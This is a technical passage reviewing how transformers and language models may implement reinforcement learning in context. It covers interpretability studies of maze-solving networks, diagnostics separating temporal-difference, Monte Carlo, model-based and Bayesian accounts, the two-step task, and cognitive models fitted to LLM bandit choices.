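A model-based planner would use the transitions that lie between the query state and the reward. Fang and Rajan therefore measured how much each context token influenced the choice, using integrated gradients. This method compares the real input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ and gives input component $i$ the score

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

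where $F$ is the output of interest. The scores of all components add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, the total change in output.

Fang and Rajan's baseline removes only the actions from the context. States and rewards are identical in $x$ and $x'$, so their scores are zero even if the network depends on them heavily. A planner could link each state to the one that followed it, and would then need action information only for its first move. Low scores for the middle of the route would therefore not be evidence against this kind of planning.

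In a more direct test, Fang and Rajan used masking to block access to the states along the path between the query and the reward, and found that the network did not depend on reading them when it made its choice. This is good evidence that the query token does not step through the route one state at a time. The network may still have worked out the route beforehand, because information about the intermediate states may have reached other tokens before the query token reads those tokens.

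### A heading in the gridworlds

In the gridworlds, probes recovered each state's position and the angle from the query state to the goal. Fang and Rajan infer that the network treats the grid as a Euclidean plane and computes a heading.

A heading is sufficient in an open grid. If the goal is $\Delta x$ columns east and $\Delta y$ rows north, any move that reduces one of these differences is optimal, and the angle

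$$\theta=\operatorname{atan2}(\Delta y,\Delta x)$$

identifies those moves. At $\theta=0$, only east is right, while between 0 and 90 degrees both north and east are. The distance is irrelevant. A goal one step away in each direction and a goal four steps away in each direction have the same heading of 45 degrees, although with $\gamma=0.9$ and a single reward of 1 on arrival the values are 0.9 and 0.48. A network that computes only the heading can thus act optimally without representing values. It would also take shortcuts, since the angle doesn't depend on which routes the agent has travelled.

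The probes alone do not prove that the network uses the angle. An angle can be calculated from two positions, so a probe might decode it even if the network never uses it. A useful test would be to block the direct path with a wall that appears in the record. A network following a heading would still move towards the wall, whereas a planner would go around it.

### Marked routes in the mazes

In a branching maze, the path to a nearby goal may first lead away from it, so the goal's direction is a poor guide. Fang and Rajan infer that in mazes the network instead tags the context tokens on the path to the reward. In this strategy, the tags start at the goal and spread outward as the network joins one stretch of path to the next.

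One example is a tree with seven states. The root leads to A and B, A leads to A1 and A2, and B leads to B1 and B2. The reward of 1 is at A2, and again $\gamma=0.9$.

| State | Steps to reward | Value | On the path from the root | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | yes | down to A2 |
| Root | 2 | 0.9 | yes | down to A |
| A1 | 2 | 0.9 | no | up |
| B | 3 | 0.81 | no | up |
| B1, B2 | 4 | 0.73 | no | up |

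Two marked transitions, from the root to A and from A to A2, are enough to determine the best move from any position. If a marked transition starts there, the best move is to follow it, and otherwise it is to go up the tree. Because this rule works from any starting point, the network can prepare the marks before the query arrives. It doesn't need to compare values or simulate routes.

The same rule would also let a network with truncated values choose correctly at B1 and B2, which would still have a value of zero after three TD updates, because going up is correct there. This makes tags that spread backward from a reward easy to confuse with values that do the same. In the table, the root and A1 have the same value, but only the root is on the path, so a TD network should represent them similarly in this respect and a tagging network should not. Copying the tag from the root's tokens to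 A1's would then test whether the tag controls the choice.

The evidence for both strategies comes from selected networks. Fang and Rajan trained with five random seeds and two dropout rates (dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training) and analysed the run with the best validation result. This is a sensible way to choose a network to study, but it doesn't show how often training produces the same strategy, and a run with slightly lower accuracy might have learned values instead.

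### Whether work done in advance is planning

Fang and Rajan define decision time as the computations at the query token, and they count only a search at that token as planning. Reinforcement-learning researchers often use "planning" more broadly. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which an agent uses a model to improve its next choice, from background planning, in which it uses a model to improve itself while it isn't interacting with the environment.

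The maze strategy closely resembles background planning. In Dyna, a classical example, an agent updates its action values between real moves, using transitions generated by a model. Prioritised sweeping is a refinement that starts from a surprising event, such as an unexpected reward, and works back through the states that could have led to it. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* discusses human replay in the same terms, and links the replay of memories during rest to people's later ability to revise a plan. *Exploring replay* describes a theory by Mattar and Daw in which every replayed experience is a planning computation, equivalent to one step of value iteration for a single state and action. In this sense, a network is planning when it joins remembered transitions backward from a reward before it has a decision to make.

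There are two reasons to hesitate before calling this background planning. First, background planning in these theories changes values, and the tags may not be values. The decoding results do not establish whether the tags differ from truncated values. Second, background planning requires a model, while the context contains actual transitions. This second reason is weak in a maze where each action always has the same result, because a list of observed transitions is then a model of the part of the maze the agent has visited.

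The gridworld strategy is harder to call planning in either sense, because computing an angle between two positions involves no sequence of actions. However, working out the positions from a record of moves requires something like a model of the grid.

The masking result supports the conclusion that the network does not search at the query token, but it does not rule out all model-based planning. For the mazes, Fang and Rajan's description of the stored computation is compatible with planning in advance, and they deny only a match with *standard* model-based planning.

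*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows decision-time planning in another trained network, an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent has no built-in model, but it forms internal plans that predict the long-term effects of its actions, and intervening on those plans changes what it does. It also performs better when given extra computation before acting, as one would expect if it were still searching. The maze transformer cannot use extra time this way because its depth is fixed.

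### Other networks that find paths

Work on path-finding without rewards makes the maze strategy more credible. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters on random binary trees of 16 nodes. The input listed the edges in random order, followed by the goal and the root, and the model had to output the path between them. It gave the correct path for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 unseen trees.

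The first layer copies the name of each edge's source node to the token of its target node. A linear probe for the full edge had an F1 score of 0.11 before this layer and a perfect 1.00 after it. The network then copies the goal to the last token. Each later layer looks up the edge that ends at the current node and fetches its source, so a six-layer network can climb five levels, one for each layer after the first.

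For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores these pieces of the path at other tokens, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. It later merges the pieces at the last token. This is direct evidence that a trained transformer can use its input tokens as working memory for parts of a path.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the backward climb by causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from a different input that should mean the same thing. They chose pairs of trees with the same node a given number of levels above the goal and swapped the output of the head that should fetch that node. If $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact network, $L_{\text{random}}$ that of uniform guessing and $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ the loss after the swap, the share of performance that survives is

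$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{random}}}$$

For paths of up to five steps, it was close to 100 per cent. This procedure tests what an activation represents, which masking does not. It would also suit the maze tags, because the tagging hypothesis predicts which tokens in two different mazes should be interchangeable.

In the tree task, the main backward chaining takes place at the last token, so it happens at decision time under Fang and Rajan's definition. The order of the input explains why the maze task differs. In the tree task, the goal comes after the map, so the model cannot start chaining backward from it any earlier. In the maze task, the reward is already in the record, and only the starting point is missing. Reordering the same information in the prompt could therefore turn one kind of planning into the other.

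Small transformers solve such problems in different ways. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) proposes that each node's token stores the set of nodes reachable from that node, or the set that can reach it, and that each layer merges two such sets. The range can then double with every layer instead of growing by one step, so three layers could in principle cover eight steps. A network's depth therefore does not reliably indicate how far its stored paths extend. *Spectral Journey* (2025) reports that two-layer transformers learned to predict shortest paths on graphs of up to 10 nodes by a spectral method, which uses eigenvectors of a matrix describing the graph's connections. These results support the claim that a transformer may learn a procedure nobody had proposed for the task.

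### Larger networks

No independent replication of Fang and Rajan's study seems to have been published. The closest analysis of a larger model is *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, by Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025). They trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 4×4 grids whose nodes had arbitrary two-letter names that changed from grid to grid. One model learned to continue random walks. Others learned to produce the shortest path between two nodes after seeing a walk through the grid.

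The random-walk model developed a map of the nodes, and by the eighth of its twelve layers a linear probe could recover their coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.93. Baumgartner and colleagues then set the activations of all past direction tokens to zero at the input to a chosen layer and had the model complete loops of four to twelve moves. Accuracy was near zero when they did this in the early layers but 100 per cent from layer 8 onwards, because the model had by then moved the information about directions elsewhere. The test does not show whether that information went to the node tokens in the context or to the final token, and only storage in the node tokens would be caching in the sense meant here.

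The shortest-path models kept depending on the direction tokens, and their accuracy recovered only gradually across the layers. Their representations also lacked a clean grid, even after further training on random walks as context. In the small gridworlds, by contrast, a network trained on optimal actions did have readable positions. The two studies differ in size, input format and state encodings, so neither refutes the other, but together they suggest that training on optimal actions does not guarantee a map.

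*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites similar findings by Nolte and colleagues and by Spies and colleagues in maze transformers, where the activations at a single token contain the connectivity of the whole maze. These networks were also trained on mazes, so the findings show that such training can produce this representation, but not that a general language model has it.

For models trained on ordinary text, the evidence is more mixed. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes pre-caching, where a model computes something at one token only because it will be useful at a later one, from breadcrumbs, where the features useful at the current token also happen to be useful later. The maze tags would be pre-caching if the network has no use for them until a query arrives. The experiments found little pre-caching in GPT-2 and more in larger models. *Understanding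 the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that in Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less to predicting later tokens than features that were directly useful at their own position. Being able to predict future tokens from current activations is therefore not a sign that the model has stored a plan.

A model can also store a map and still fail to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gave language models sequences of arbitrary words generated by a random walk over a hidden graph. With enough context, the models' representations of the words took on the geometry of the graph, but the models often failed to use that geometry on a different task. The small maze network, by contrast, had trained on the same task that required its stored results.

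## Observations that separate temporal-difference, Monte Carlo, model-based and Bayesian accounts

In the maze example, a network that marks routes and one that stores truncated values choose the same moves. Other accounts also predict the same behavior on many tasks, so separating them requires either a record on which their predictions differ or a way to inspect the steps between input and output. Very small records are enough for either method.

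### Eight episodes

A standard textbook example has two states, A and B, and no discounting. One episode goes from A to B with a reward of 0, then ends with another reward of 0. Seven more episodes start at B and end immediately, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. A reward of 1 therefore followed 6 of the 8 visits to B, while the only visit to A led to a total reward of 0.

| Method | Value of A | Value of B |
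|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0 | 0.75 |
| Batch TD, run until it converges | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Estimated model | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bayesian, with a uniform prior on B's payout rate and A known to lead to B | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Monte Carlo estimation fits the existing data best, with no error for A. If arriving from A changed B's payout, the other seven episodes would be misleading. In a Markov process, however, what happens after B does not depend on how the process got there, so 0.75 should be the better prediction for future visits to A. Training on Markov tasks therefore pushes a network away from answering 0, whatever mechanism it uses to get a better answer.

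The Bayesian estimate is (6+1)/(8+2) = 0.7, which is close to 0.75, and with ten times as many episodes in the same proportions it would be 0.744. The estimate also depends on what the learner assumes. With a uniform prior on whether A leads to B or ends the episode with nothing, after one observed move to B the chance that A leads to B is 2/3, and the value of A is only 0.47. A test of the Bayesian account therefore needs short records and a known distribution of training tasks.

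Several methods can also produce the same value. TD($\lambda$) gives A the value $0.75(1-\lambda)$, which equals the Bayesian mean of 0.70 when $\lambda=1/15$. It still gives B 0.75, while the Bayesian mean for B is 0.70, so checking both states distinguishes the two methods. It is harder to rule out a TD learner that starts B's estimate at 1/2 and uses step sizes of 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/10 over the eight visits. Its estimate for B then equals the Bayesian mean exactly, and its estimate for A converges to the same number. Evidence for a posterior would have to come from behaviour that depends on its spread as well as its mean, such as exploration.

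Small edits to the record are more informative than a single answer. Suppose the episode from A ends with a 1 instead of a 0, and one of the rewarded episodes from B ends with a 0 instead of a 1. The counts and reward totals for each transition stay the same, so the TD, model-based and Bayesian estimates do not change, but the Monte Carlo estimate for A goes from 0 to 1.

Now suppose we change only the reward in one of those episodes starting at B, from 1 to 0. The Monte Carlo estimate of A's value stays at 0, but the TD and model-based estimates drop by 1/8 to 0.625, and the Bayesian estimate drops by 1/10 to 0.60. With a prior worth $m$ observations, the Bayesian estimate drops by $1/(8+m)$, so the size of the drop measures the strength of the prior.

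### Why batch TD agrees with an estimated model

Batch TD stops changing the estimate for state $s$ when the TD errors from its $N(s)$ visits add up to zero:

$$\sum_{t:\,S_t=s}\left[R_{t+1}+\gamma V(S_{t+1})-V(s)\right]=0$$

Dividing by $N(s)$ and rearranging gives

$$V(s)=\hat r(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s)V(s')$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat p$ are the average rewards and transition frequencies in the record. These are also the equations that a model-based method solves when it evaluates a fixed policy. Textbooks call the solution the certainty-equivalence estimate, because it treats the estimated model as if it were certain to be correct.

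The two methods therefore agree in output after convergence, and telling them apart requires looking at intermediate layers. If each TD layer scales a state's update by $1/N(s)$, the old estimate cancels and the layer computes

$$V_{l+1}(s)=\hat r(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s)V_l(s')$$

In the eight-episode record, all the estimates start at zero. After one layer, the estimate for B is 0.75 and the estimate for A is still 0. After two layers, both are 0.75. A network that estimated the model and solved its equations directly would not need to go through a stage where only B's estimate has changed.

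However, intermediate values don't separate TD from every model-based method. The formula from Zhao and colleagues implies that repeated sweeps over an estimated model produce the same values as TD at each step. *Model-Free Policy Evaluation* (Brunskill, 2026) describes this sweep, for a known model, as dynamic programming, and the blog post *Batch TD(0) as Dynamic Programming on the Empirical MRP* connects it to batch TD. An MRP, or Markov reward process, is a Markov decision process with the policy fixed.

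TD and model-based networks store different information. After one layer, a TD network like the one Wang, Blaser and colleagues constructed has an error of 0.75 at the transition from A to B, 0.25 at each of the six rewarded endings, and −0.75 at each of the two unrewarded ones. A model-based network needs only the summary that A leads to B and that the average reward from B is 0.75. Researchers could test which kind a network is by blocking the later layers' access to the original transitions. A network that has already formed its summary would be unaffected, while one that recomputes the individual errors would stop improving its estimates.

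Longer chains provide another test, because one-step TD extends its range by only one transition per layer. A model-based network could double its range with each layer by merging stretches of path, as transformers trained on graph search may do. Accurate values beyond the range of one-step TD would therefore be evidence against it, but values that spread one step per layer would fit both TD and a model-based sweep.

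A network with few layers can also look like it is doing Monte Carlo estimation even if every layer performs a correct TD update. If the eight-episode record goes through the linear construction with $C=I$, each layer divides the updates by nine, the total number of transitions, instead of by the number of visits to each state. The estimate for A is then 0 after one layer, 0.07 after two and 0.15 after three, so a three-layer network's answer would be closer to the Monte Carlo value of 0 than to the TD value of 0.75. The edited records would still distinguish the two methods, because changing a reward in an episode that starts at B would change the network's estimate for A.

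### Cases in which the outputs differ

The exact agreement requires a separate estimate for every state. Suppose the value estimate is $w\phi(s)$, with $\phi(A)=1$ and $\phi(B)=2$. Batch TD on the eight episodes converges to $w=12/31$, which gives A about 0.39 and B about 0.77. A model-based method that keeps a table of states still gives 0.75 for both. With overlapping features, outputs alone can therefore distinguish linear TD from a tabular model. But a model fitted by least squares to predict the next state's features and the reward from the current features also gives $w=12/31$, so its outputs match those of linear TD.

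Batch TD and a model-based method can also disagree when the model-based method knows the policy. Suppose a policy chooses left and right equally often, left always gives a reward of 1, and right always gives 0. If the record contains three left choices and one right choice, batch TD estimates the state's value as 0.75. A model-based method that knows the policy and estimates each action's outcome separately gives the correct value, 0.5.

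*Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) introduces a TD method that makes the same correction. It estimates how often each action occurred in the record and reweights the updates to match the policy's true probabilities. In this example, it gives each left choice a weight of 2/3 and the right choice a weight of 2, so the average is again 0.5. On three value-estimation tasks, the corrected method had lower mean squared error than ordinary batch TD. An answer of 0.5 would be evidence against a network using ordinary batch TD, but would not establish that it uses a model. The prompts in the TD constructions for policy evaluation cannot be used for this test because they contain neither the actions nor the policy.

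### The two-step task

Psychologists and neuroscientists use a behavioural test to tell model-based choices from model-free ones. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the original version. On each trial, a participant chooses between two options, here called left and right. Left leads to state X on 70 per cent of trials and to state Y on the rest, and these probabilities are reversed for right. At X or Y, the participant makes a second choice, which may earn money. The reward probabilities drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75.

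Trials with a rare transition distinguish simple model-free learners from model-based ones. Suppose a participant chooses left, lands in Y and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner credits the choice it made and becomes more likely to choose left again. A model-based learner raises its estimate of Y's value and becomes more likely to choose right, because right usually leads there.

For instance, suppose that all estimates start at 0.5, there is only one action at Y, and the learning rate is 0.5. The model-free value of left rises to 0.75 while right stays at 0.5. For the model-based learner, the value of Y rises to 0.75, and the values of the two options become

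$$Q(\text{left})=0.7(0.5)+0.3(0.75)=0.575,\qquad Q(\text{right})=0.3(0.5)+0.7(0.75)=0.675$$

Researchers usually summarise behaviour by the stay probability, the probability of repeating the first choice on the next trial. In the simple model-free pattern, it depends on whether the last trial paid. In the model-based pattern, a reward raises it after a common transition and lowers it after a rare one. A logistic regression measures the two patterns together:

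$$\log\frac{P(\text{stay})}{1-P(\text{stay})}=\beta_0+\beta_RR+\beta_TT+\beta_II$$

$R$ is +0.5 after a reward and −0.5 otherwise, and $T$ is +0.5 after a common transition and −0.5 after a rare one. $I$ is +0.5 after a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one, and −0.5 otherwise. A positive $\beta_I$ is the usual sign of model-based control.

### A model-free trainer and a network that looks model-based

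Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues gave a version of this task to a recurrent network with 48 hidden units, which they trained with a model-free actor-critic algorithm. Common transitions had a probability of 0.75, and the transition probabilities never changed. One second-step state gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, with the states' roles assigned at random in each ten-trial episode.

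After training, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and measured the stay probabilities. The network showed the model-based pattern, repeating a choice when the reward followed a common transition and switching when it followed a rare one. So the algorithm that trains a network's weights need not resemble the strategy the network uses within an episode. But the result does not show that the network plans with a model, and Wang and colleagues did not claim this.

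### How model-free agents produce the same pattern

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulated agents to find out when the two-step analysis goes wrong. In the original task, their best model-free agent earned a reward on 55.8 per cent of trials and their best model-based agent on 55.7 per cent, so planning gave no advantage. They therefore built a reduced version with a common-transition probability of 0.8, a single action at each second-step state, and reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that swapped every 50 trials. In this version, the model-based agent earned a reward on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4 per cent.

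In this clearer version, the model-free agent also showed the supposed sign of model-based control, even though its update ignored transitions. This happened because the agent's preferences at the start of a trial are correlated with that trial's transition and reward. A strong preference for one option usually means that the agent has found the better one. Choosing the better option leads to a rewarded common or an unrewarded rare transition 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the worse option. The agent then tends to repeat its choice because of the preference it already had, but the regression attributes the repetition to the last trial's transition and reward.

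Akam and colleagues confirmed that adding a term for whether the last choice was correct removed the model-free agent's interaction effect. The model-based agent's effect fell by about a third but remained clear. When the reward probabilities drifted, the term also had to reflect the size of the difference between the two states.

The same problem probably affects the recurrent network's result. With reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the percentages become 90 and 10, which makes the confound stronger than in the reduced task. Wang and colleagues applied the conventional analysis, so their network could have shown some of the model-based pattern just by finding the better option and repeating it.

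With a frozen network, researchers can control for earlier preferences more cleanly than by adding a regression term. They can present two records that are identical except for the transition on the last trial, and compare the resulting choice probabilities. The preferences at the start of that trial are the same in both runs, so they cannot explain a difference. Researchers cannot do this with animals, because they cannot replay an animal's history with a different last event.

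This would not rule out a model-free agent with a richer description of its situation. Akam and colleagues' "reward-as-cue" agent uses the location and outcome of the last trial as a cue for the next choice. It learns to choose left after a reward at X or no reward at Y, and right in the other two cases. The agent follows this fixed habit without predicting where an action will lead, but its choices still show a strong interaction between transition and reward.

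In the recurrent network's task, the same rule would select the better option with probability 0.9 on every trial after the first. It would earn a reward on 66 per cent of those trials, compared with 70 per cent for always choosing the better option. Training a network on reward therefore does little to favour anything more elaborate.

The rule uses only the last trial, so a regression that includes earlier trials can detect it. Akam and colleagues' "latent-state" agent is harder to detect because it accumulates evidence about which second-step state is currently better. Under the probabilities in the recurrent network's task, one reward at X raises the probability that X is the better state from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second raises it to about 0.99. The agent then uses a fixed rule to turn this belief into a choice.

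Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that performs Bayesian updating but doesn't plan. In their reduced task, its rewards did not differ significantly from a model-based agent's, and the influence of past trials faded in a similar way for both. They could still distinguish the two by fitting both models to the choices, using ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, but they warn that smaller experimental datasets may not be enough. Trained networks can generate as many trials as researchers need, but model fitting only identifies the best of the candidates, and the network may use a strategy that is not among them.

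Wang and colleagues accept this objection and suspect that their network is a model-free system with a suitable state representation. They also cite work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes approximated dynamic programming, and argue that more varied tasks may lead to more explicitly model-based strategies.

### What the task measures in a transformer

The two-step test was designed for learners that update a few stored values after each trial. A transformer can reprocess all its past trials before every choice, which changes what behavior counts as evidence of model-free learning.

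Suppose that left has led to X three times and to Y once, right has done the reverse, and each option and each state has paid in two of its four trials. On the next trial, left leads to Y and pays. Monte Carlo estimation now values left at 3/5 and right at 1/2, so it favours left. Batch TD first raises Y's value to 3/5 and then averages the values of the states each option led to:

$$Q(\text{left})=\tfrac35\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac25\cdot\tfrac35=0.54,\qquad Q(\text{right})=\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac35=0.575$$

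Batch TD switches to right, as a model-based method would. A transformer that ran enough TD updates over its context would therefore appear model-based in the two-step task without estimating a model. For in-context learners, the task can distinguish Monte Carlo estimation from methods that combine information across trials, but not batch TD from planning.

The same applies to outcome devaluation, which Akam and colleagues describe as the traditional standard for detecting a model. An animal learns to press two levers for different foods, and the experimenter then makes one food unattractive by pairing it with illness. The animal is then tested without being given any food. An animal that predicts the outcome of each lever avoids the lever for the devalued food, while an animal that relies on stored lever values does not.

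An in-context TD learner could pass an analogous test. If eight more episodes that start at B and end with a reward of 0 are added to the eight-episode record, B's average drops to 6/16. Batch TD lowers its estimate for A to the same value, even though none of the new episodes visits A. An online TD learner that had discarded the earlier transitions would leave A's value unchanged.

Changing the transitions makes habits based on the location of rewards less useful. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a two-step task in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. A reward at a given location then favours left under one arrangement and right under the other, so no fixed rule from reward location to action works throughout. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses a version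 that explicitly signals such reversals.

This change is probably a weaker safeguard for networks than for animals. Two arrangements of the transitions and two possible better states give only four combinations, so a network trained on thousands of episodes could learn to infer which one is current and respond with a fixed rule. A stronger test would use more second-step states and reserve some arrangements for testing, so that the network had to work out the consequences of transitions it had never seen together in training.

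### Diagnostics for each account

The table shows what each method predicts when implemented exactly, for tasks whose probabilities stay constant. Real networks may only approximate these methods. For example, sorting the pulls in a bandit record doesn't change the answer of any of the four batch methods, so the order effects that Chen and colleagues found in bandit transformers count against exact implementations of all four. Fang and Rajan's masking experiment leaves several columns undecided because it tests when a network combines transitions rather than which method it uses.

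| Diagnostic | Monte Carlo | Batch TD | Model-based | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the record | Order within an episode matters because it determines the returns | No effect if each state stays paired with its successor | No effect if each state stays paired with its successor | No effect if the sufficient statistics stay the same |
| Depth | One layer can average returns over any distance | Rewards reach one more transition per layer with one-step updates | Same as TD for a sweep, faster if the network combines transitions | No fixed prediction |
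| Unseen transitions | Cannot join parts of different episodes | Joins observed transitions, but needs shared features to go beyond them | Joins observed transitions, and can infer others if the model includes general structure | Uses the prior to fill gaps |
| Prior | None | Only through starting values, until the updates converge | None if the model uses observed frequencies | Pulls estimates towards typical training tasks, most strongly in short records |
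| Internal variables | Returns and visit counts | Values and a TD error for each transition, both changing across layers | Transition frequencies and average rewards | Sufficient statistics and a measure of uncertainty |
| Ablations | Blocking the episodes that start at B leaves A's value unchanged | Blocking the original transitions in later layers stops further updates | Blocking the original transitions has no effect once the model has formed | Removing the counts but keeping the averages changes how strongly the prior affects the estimates |

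## Cognitive reinforcement-learning models fitted to language models' choices

The tests that best separate Monte Carlo, TD, model-based and Bayesian learning require researchers to edit records or inspect activations. Psychologists who study people can rarely do either. Instead, they take a simple learning rule with a few free parameters and search for the values that best predict a participant's choices. This procedure needs only choices and rewards, so researchers can also apply it to language models available only through a company's interface.

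The first studies in this literature treated language models as participants in psychology experiments. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 the two-step task and found signs of model-based learning, although model-free agents can produce the same signs. The CogBench benchmark (2024) turned such experiments into ten behavioural metrics. A fitted cognitive model is more specific than these metrics because it describes how each reward changes the next choice.

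### The fitting procedure

The usual starting point is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which dates from 1972 and originally described animal conditioning. After option $a$ pays reward $r$, its value moves by a fraction $\alpha$ of the prediction error:

$$V(a)\leftarrow V(a)+\alpha\left[r-V(a)\right]$$

In a bandit, this is the TD update with a fixed step size. A softmax then turns the values into choice probabilities:

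$$P(a)=\frac{\exp(\beta V(a))}{\sum_b\exp(\beta V(b))}$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly choices depend on values. At $\beta=0$ choices are random, and at high $\beta$ the model nearly always chooses the higher-valued option.

Take two options that start at 0.5, with $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=3$. If option A pays 1 and then 0, its value rises to 0.65 and falls to 0.455. If it pays 0 and then 1, its value falls to 0.35 and rises to 0.545. A has paid once in two pulls either way, but the rule now chooses A over the untried option B with probability 0.466 in the first case and 0.534 in the second. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior on a fixed payout rate would value A at 0.5 after both records. The order matters because the rule gives recent rewards more weight:

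$$V_2=0.49\times0.5+0.21\,r_1+0.3\,r_2$$

To fit the rule, researchers run it through the record of choices and rewards and compute the probability it assigns to each choice. Suppose a language model chose A and received 1, chose A again and received 0, and then chose B. The rule assigns these choices probabilities of 0.5, 0.611 and 0.534. Their product, 0.163, is the likelihood of the record, which the fitting program maximizes by adjusting $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Papers often report the average negative log-likelihood per choice, where lower is better. It is 0.605 here, compared with 0.693 for random guessing between two options.

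Different parameter values can predict nearly the same choices. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=1.5$, the second choice in this record again has probability 0.611, because after one reward only the product of the two parameters matters. The predictions first differ at the next choice, where A's probability is 0.433 instead of 0.466. Researchers therefore run parameter recovery tests, in which they simulate choices with known parameters, fit the rule to those choices and check whether the fit returns the original parameters. When $\beta$ is near zero, $\alpha$ is hard to recover even with a lot of data, because the learned values hardly affect the choices.

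A rule with more parameters can nearly always fit better, so model comparison has to penalise them. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) for a model with $k$ parameters, $N$ choices and maximum likelihood $\hat L$ is

$$\mathrm{BIC}=k\ln N-2\ln\hat L$$

and the model with the lowest BIC wins. With 96 choices, each extra parameter costs 4.6 points, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 2.3. Model recovery tests whether this comparison works. Researchers simulate choices from each candidate in turn, fit all the candidates to the results, and count how often BIC selects the one that produced the data. A successful test shows that the candidates can be told apart, but it offers no protection against a true model that nobody included.

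### Learning more from wins than from losses

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) applied this procedure to Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model. The prompt described four casinos with two slot machines each, and Claude visited every casino 24 times. Each machine paid half a dollar with a probability of either 0.25 or 0.75. Over 50 runs, the average regret per choice fell from 0.09 dollars on the first visit to 0.05 on the last.

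Schubert and colleagues compared the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a version that has separate learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors. The asymmetric version did better, with an average posterior probability of 0.93, which they calculated from the BIC values. In a single run of 96 choices, a rule could reach that figure by giving each choice about 5 per cent more probability than its rival does. The result is therefore strong evidence that the asymmetric version is the better of the two, but it doesn't show that either rule fits the choices well.

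The fitted learning rates were 0.87 for positive prediction errors and 0.10 for negative ones. If we count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, a single win raises an option's value from 0.5 to 0.935, and the value falls below 0.5 again only after six losses in a row.

The asymmetry depended on how the prompt presented the outcomes. When the prompt also reported what the other machine would have paid, Claude's choices fitted a rule that learns more from worse-than-expected outcomes on the unchosen machine. The best fit in this case was a simpler model with one learning rate for outcomes that confirm a choice and another for outcomes that contradict it. In a further experiment, half of the plays in some blocks belonged to "someone else". The best model used learning rates of 0.35 and 0.08 for Claude's own plays but a single rate for the other player's.

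Other processes could produce these regularities in Claude's choices, as Schubert and colleagues acknowledge. Every outcome in their tasks was either a win or a loss, so wins always produced positive prediction errors and losses always produced negative ones. The fits therefore cannot distinguish a model that computes prediction errors from one that gives wins more weight. A tendency to repeat choices regardless of reward could also look like a low learning rate after losses, because both keep an agent on the same machine.

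Schubert and colleagues also trained small transformers on reward, using bandits with uniformly distributed payout rates, and again found that the asymmetric rule fitted best. They conclude that asymmetric updating may be rational. But after $n$ pulls of an option, the Bayesian learner for these bandits moves its estimate by $1/(n+3)$ of the next prediction error, whether that error is positive or negative. If the trained transformers are close to Bayes-optimal, as Schubert and colleagues assume, the asymmetry may come from fitting a rule with fixed learning rates to choices that a different process generated.

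### Rewards relative to their alternatives

A language model may also transform rewards before learning from them. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B on five bandit tasks. During training, the options appeared in fixed groups of two or more, and the prompt reported the outcome of every option in the group. In a transfer phase, the models then chose between every possible pair of options without feedback. One version of the prompt listed the outcomes neutrally, while the other added explicit comparisons between them. There were 30 runs for each combination of model, task and prompt, or 1,200 in total.

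Their learning rule replaces the reward with a subjective value:

$$v=(1-\omega)\,x_{\text{abs}}+\omega\,x_{\text{rel}}$$

Here $x_{\text{abs}}$ is the reward's position in the range of all rewards so far, and $x_{\text{rel}}$ is its position among the outcomes of the current round. With two options, $x_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 for the better outcome and 0 for the worse. Hayes and colleagues built eight candidate models by combining three choices: $\omega$ fixed at zero or free, one learning rate or separate rates for confirming and contradicting outcomes, and one inverse temperature or separate ones for training and transfer. They pooled the 30 runs in each condition, fitted each model by maximum likelihood and compared the fits by BIC.

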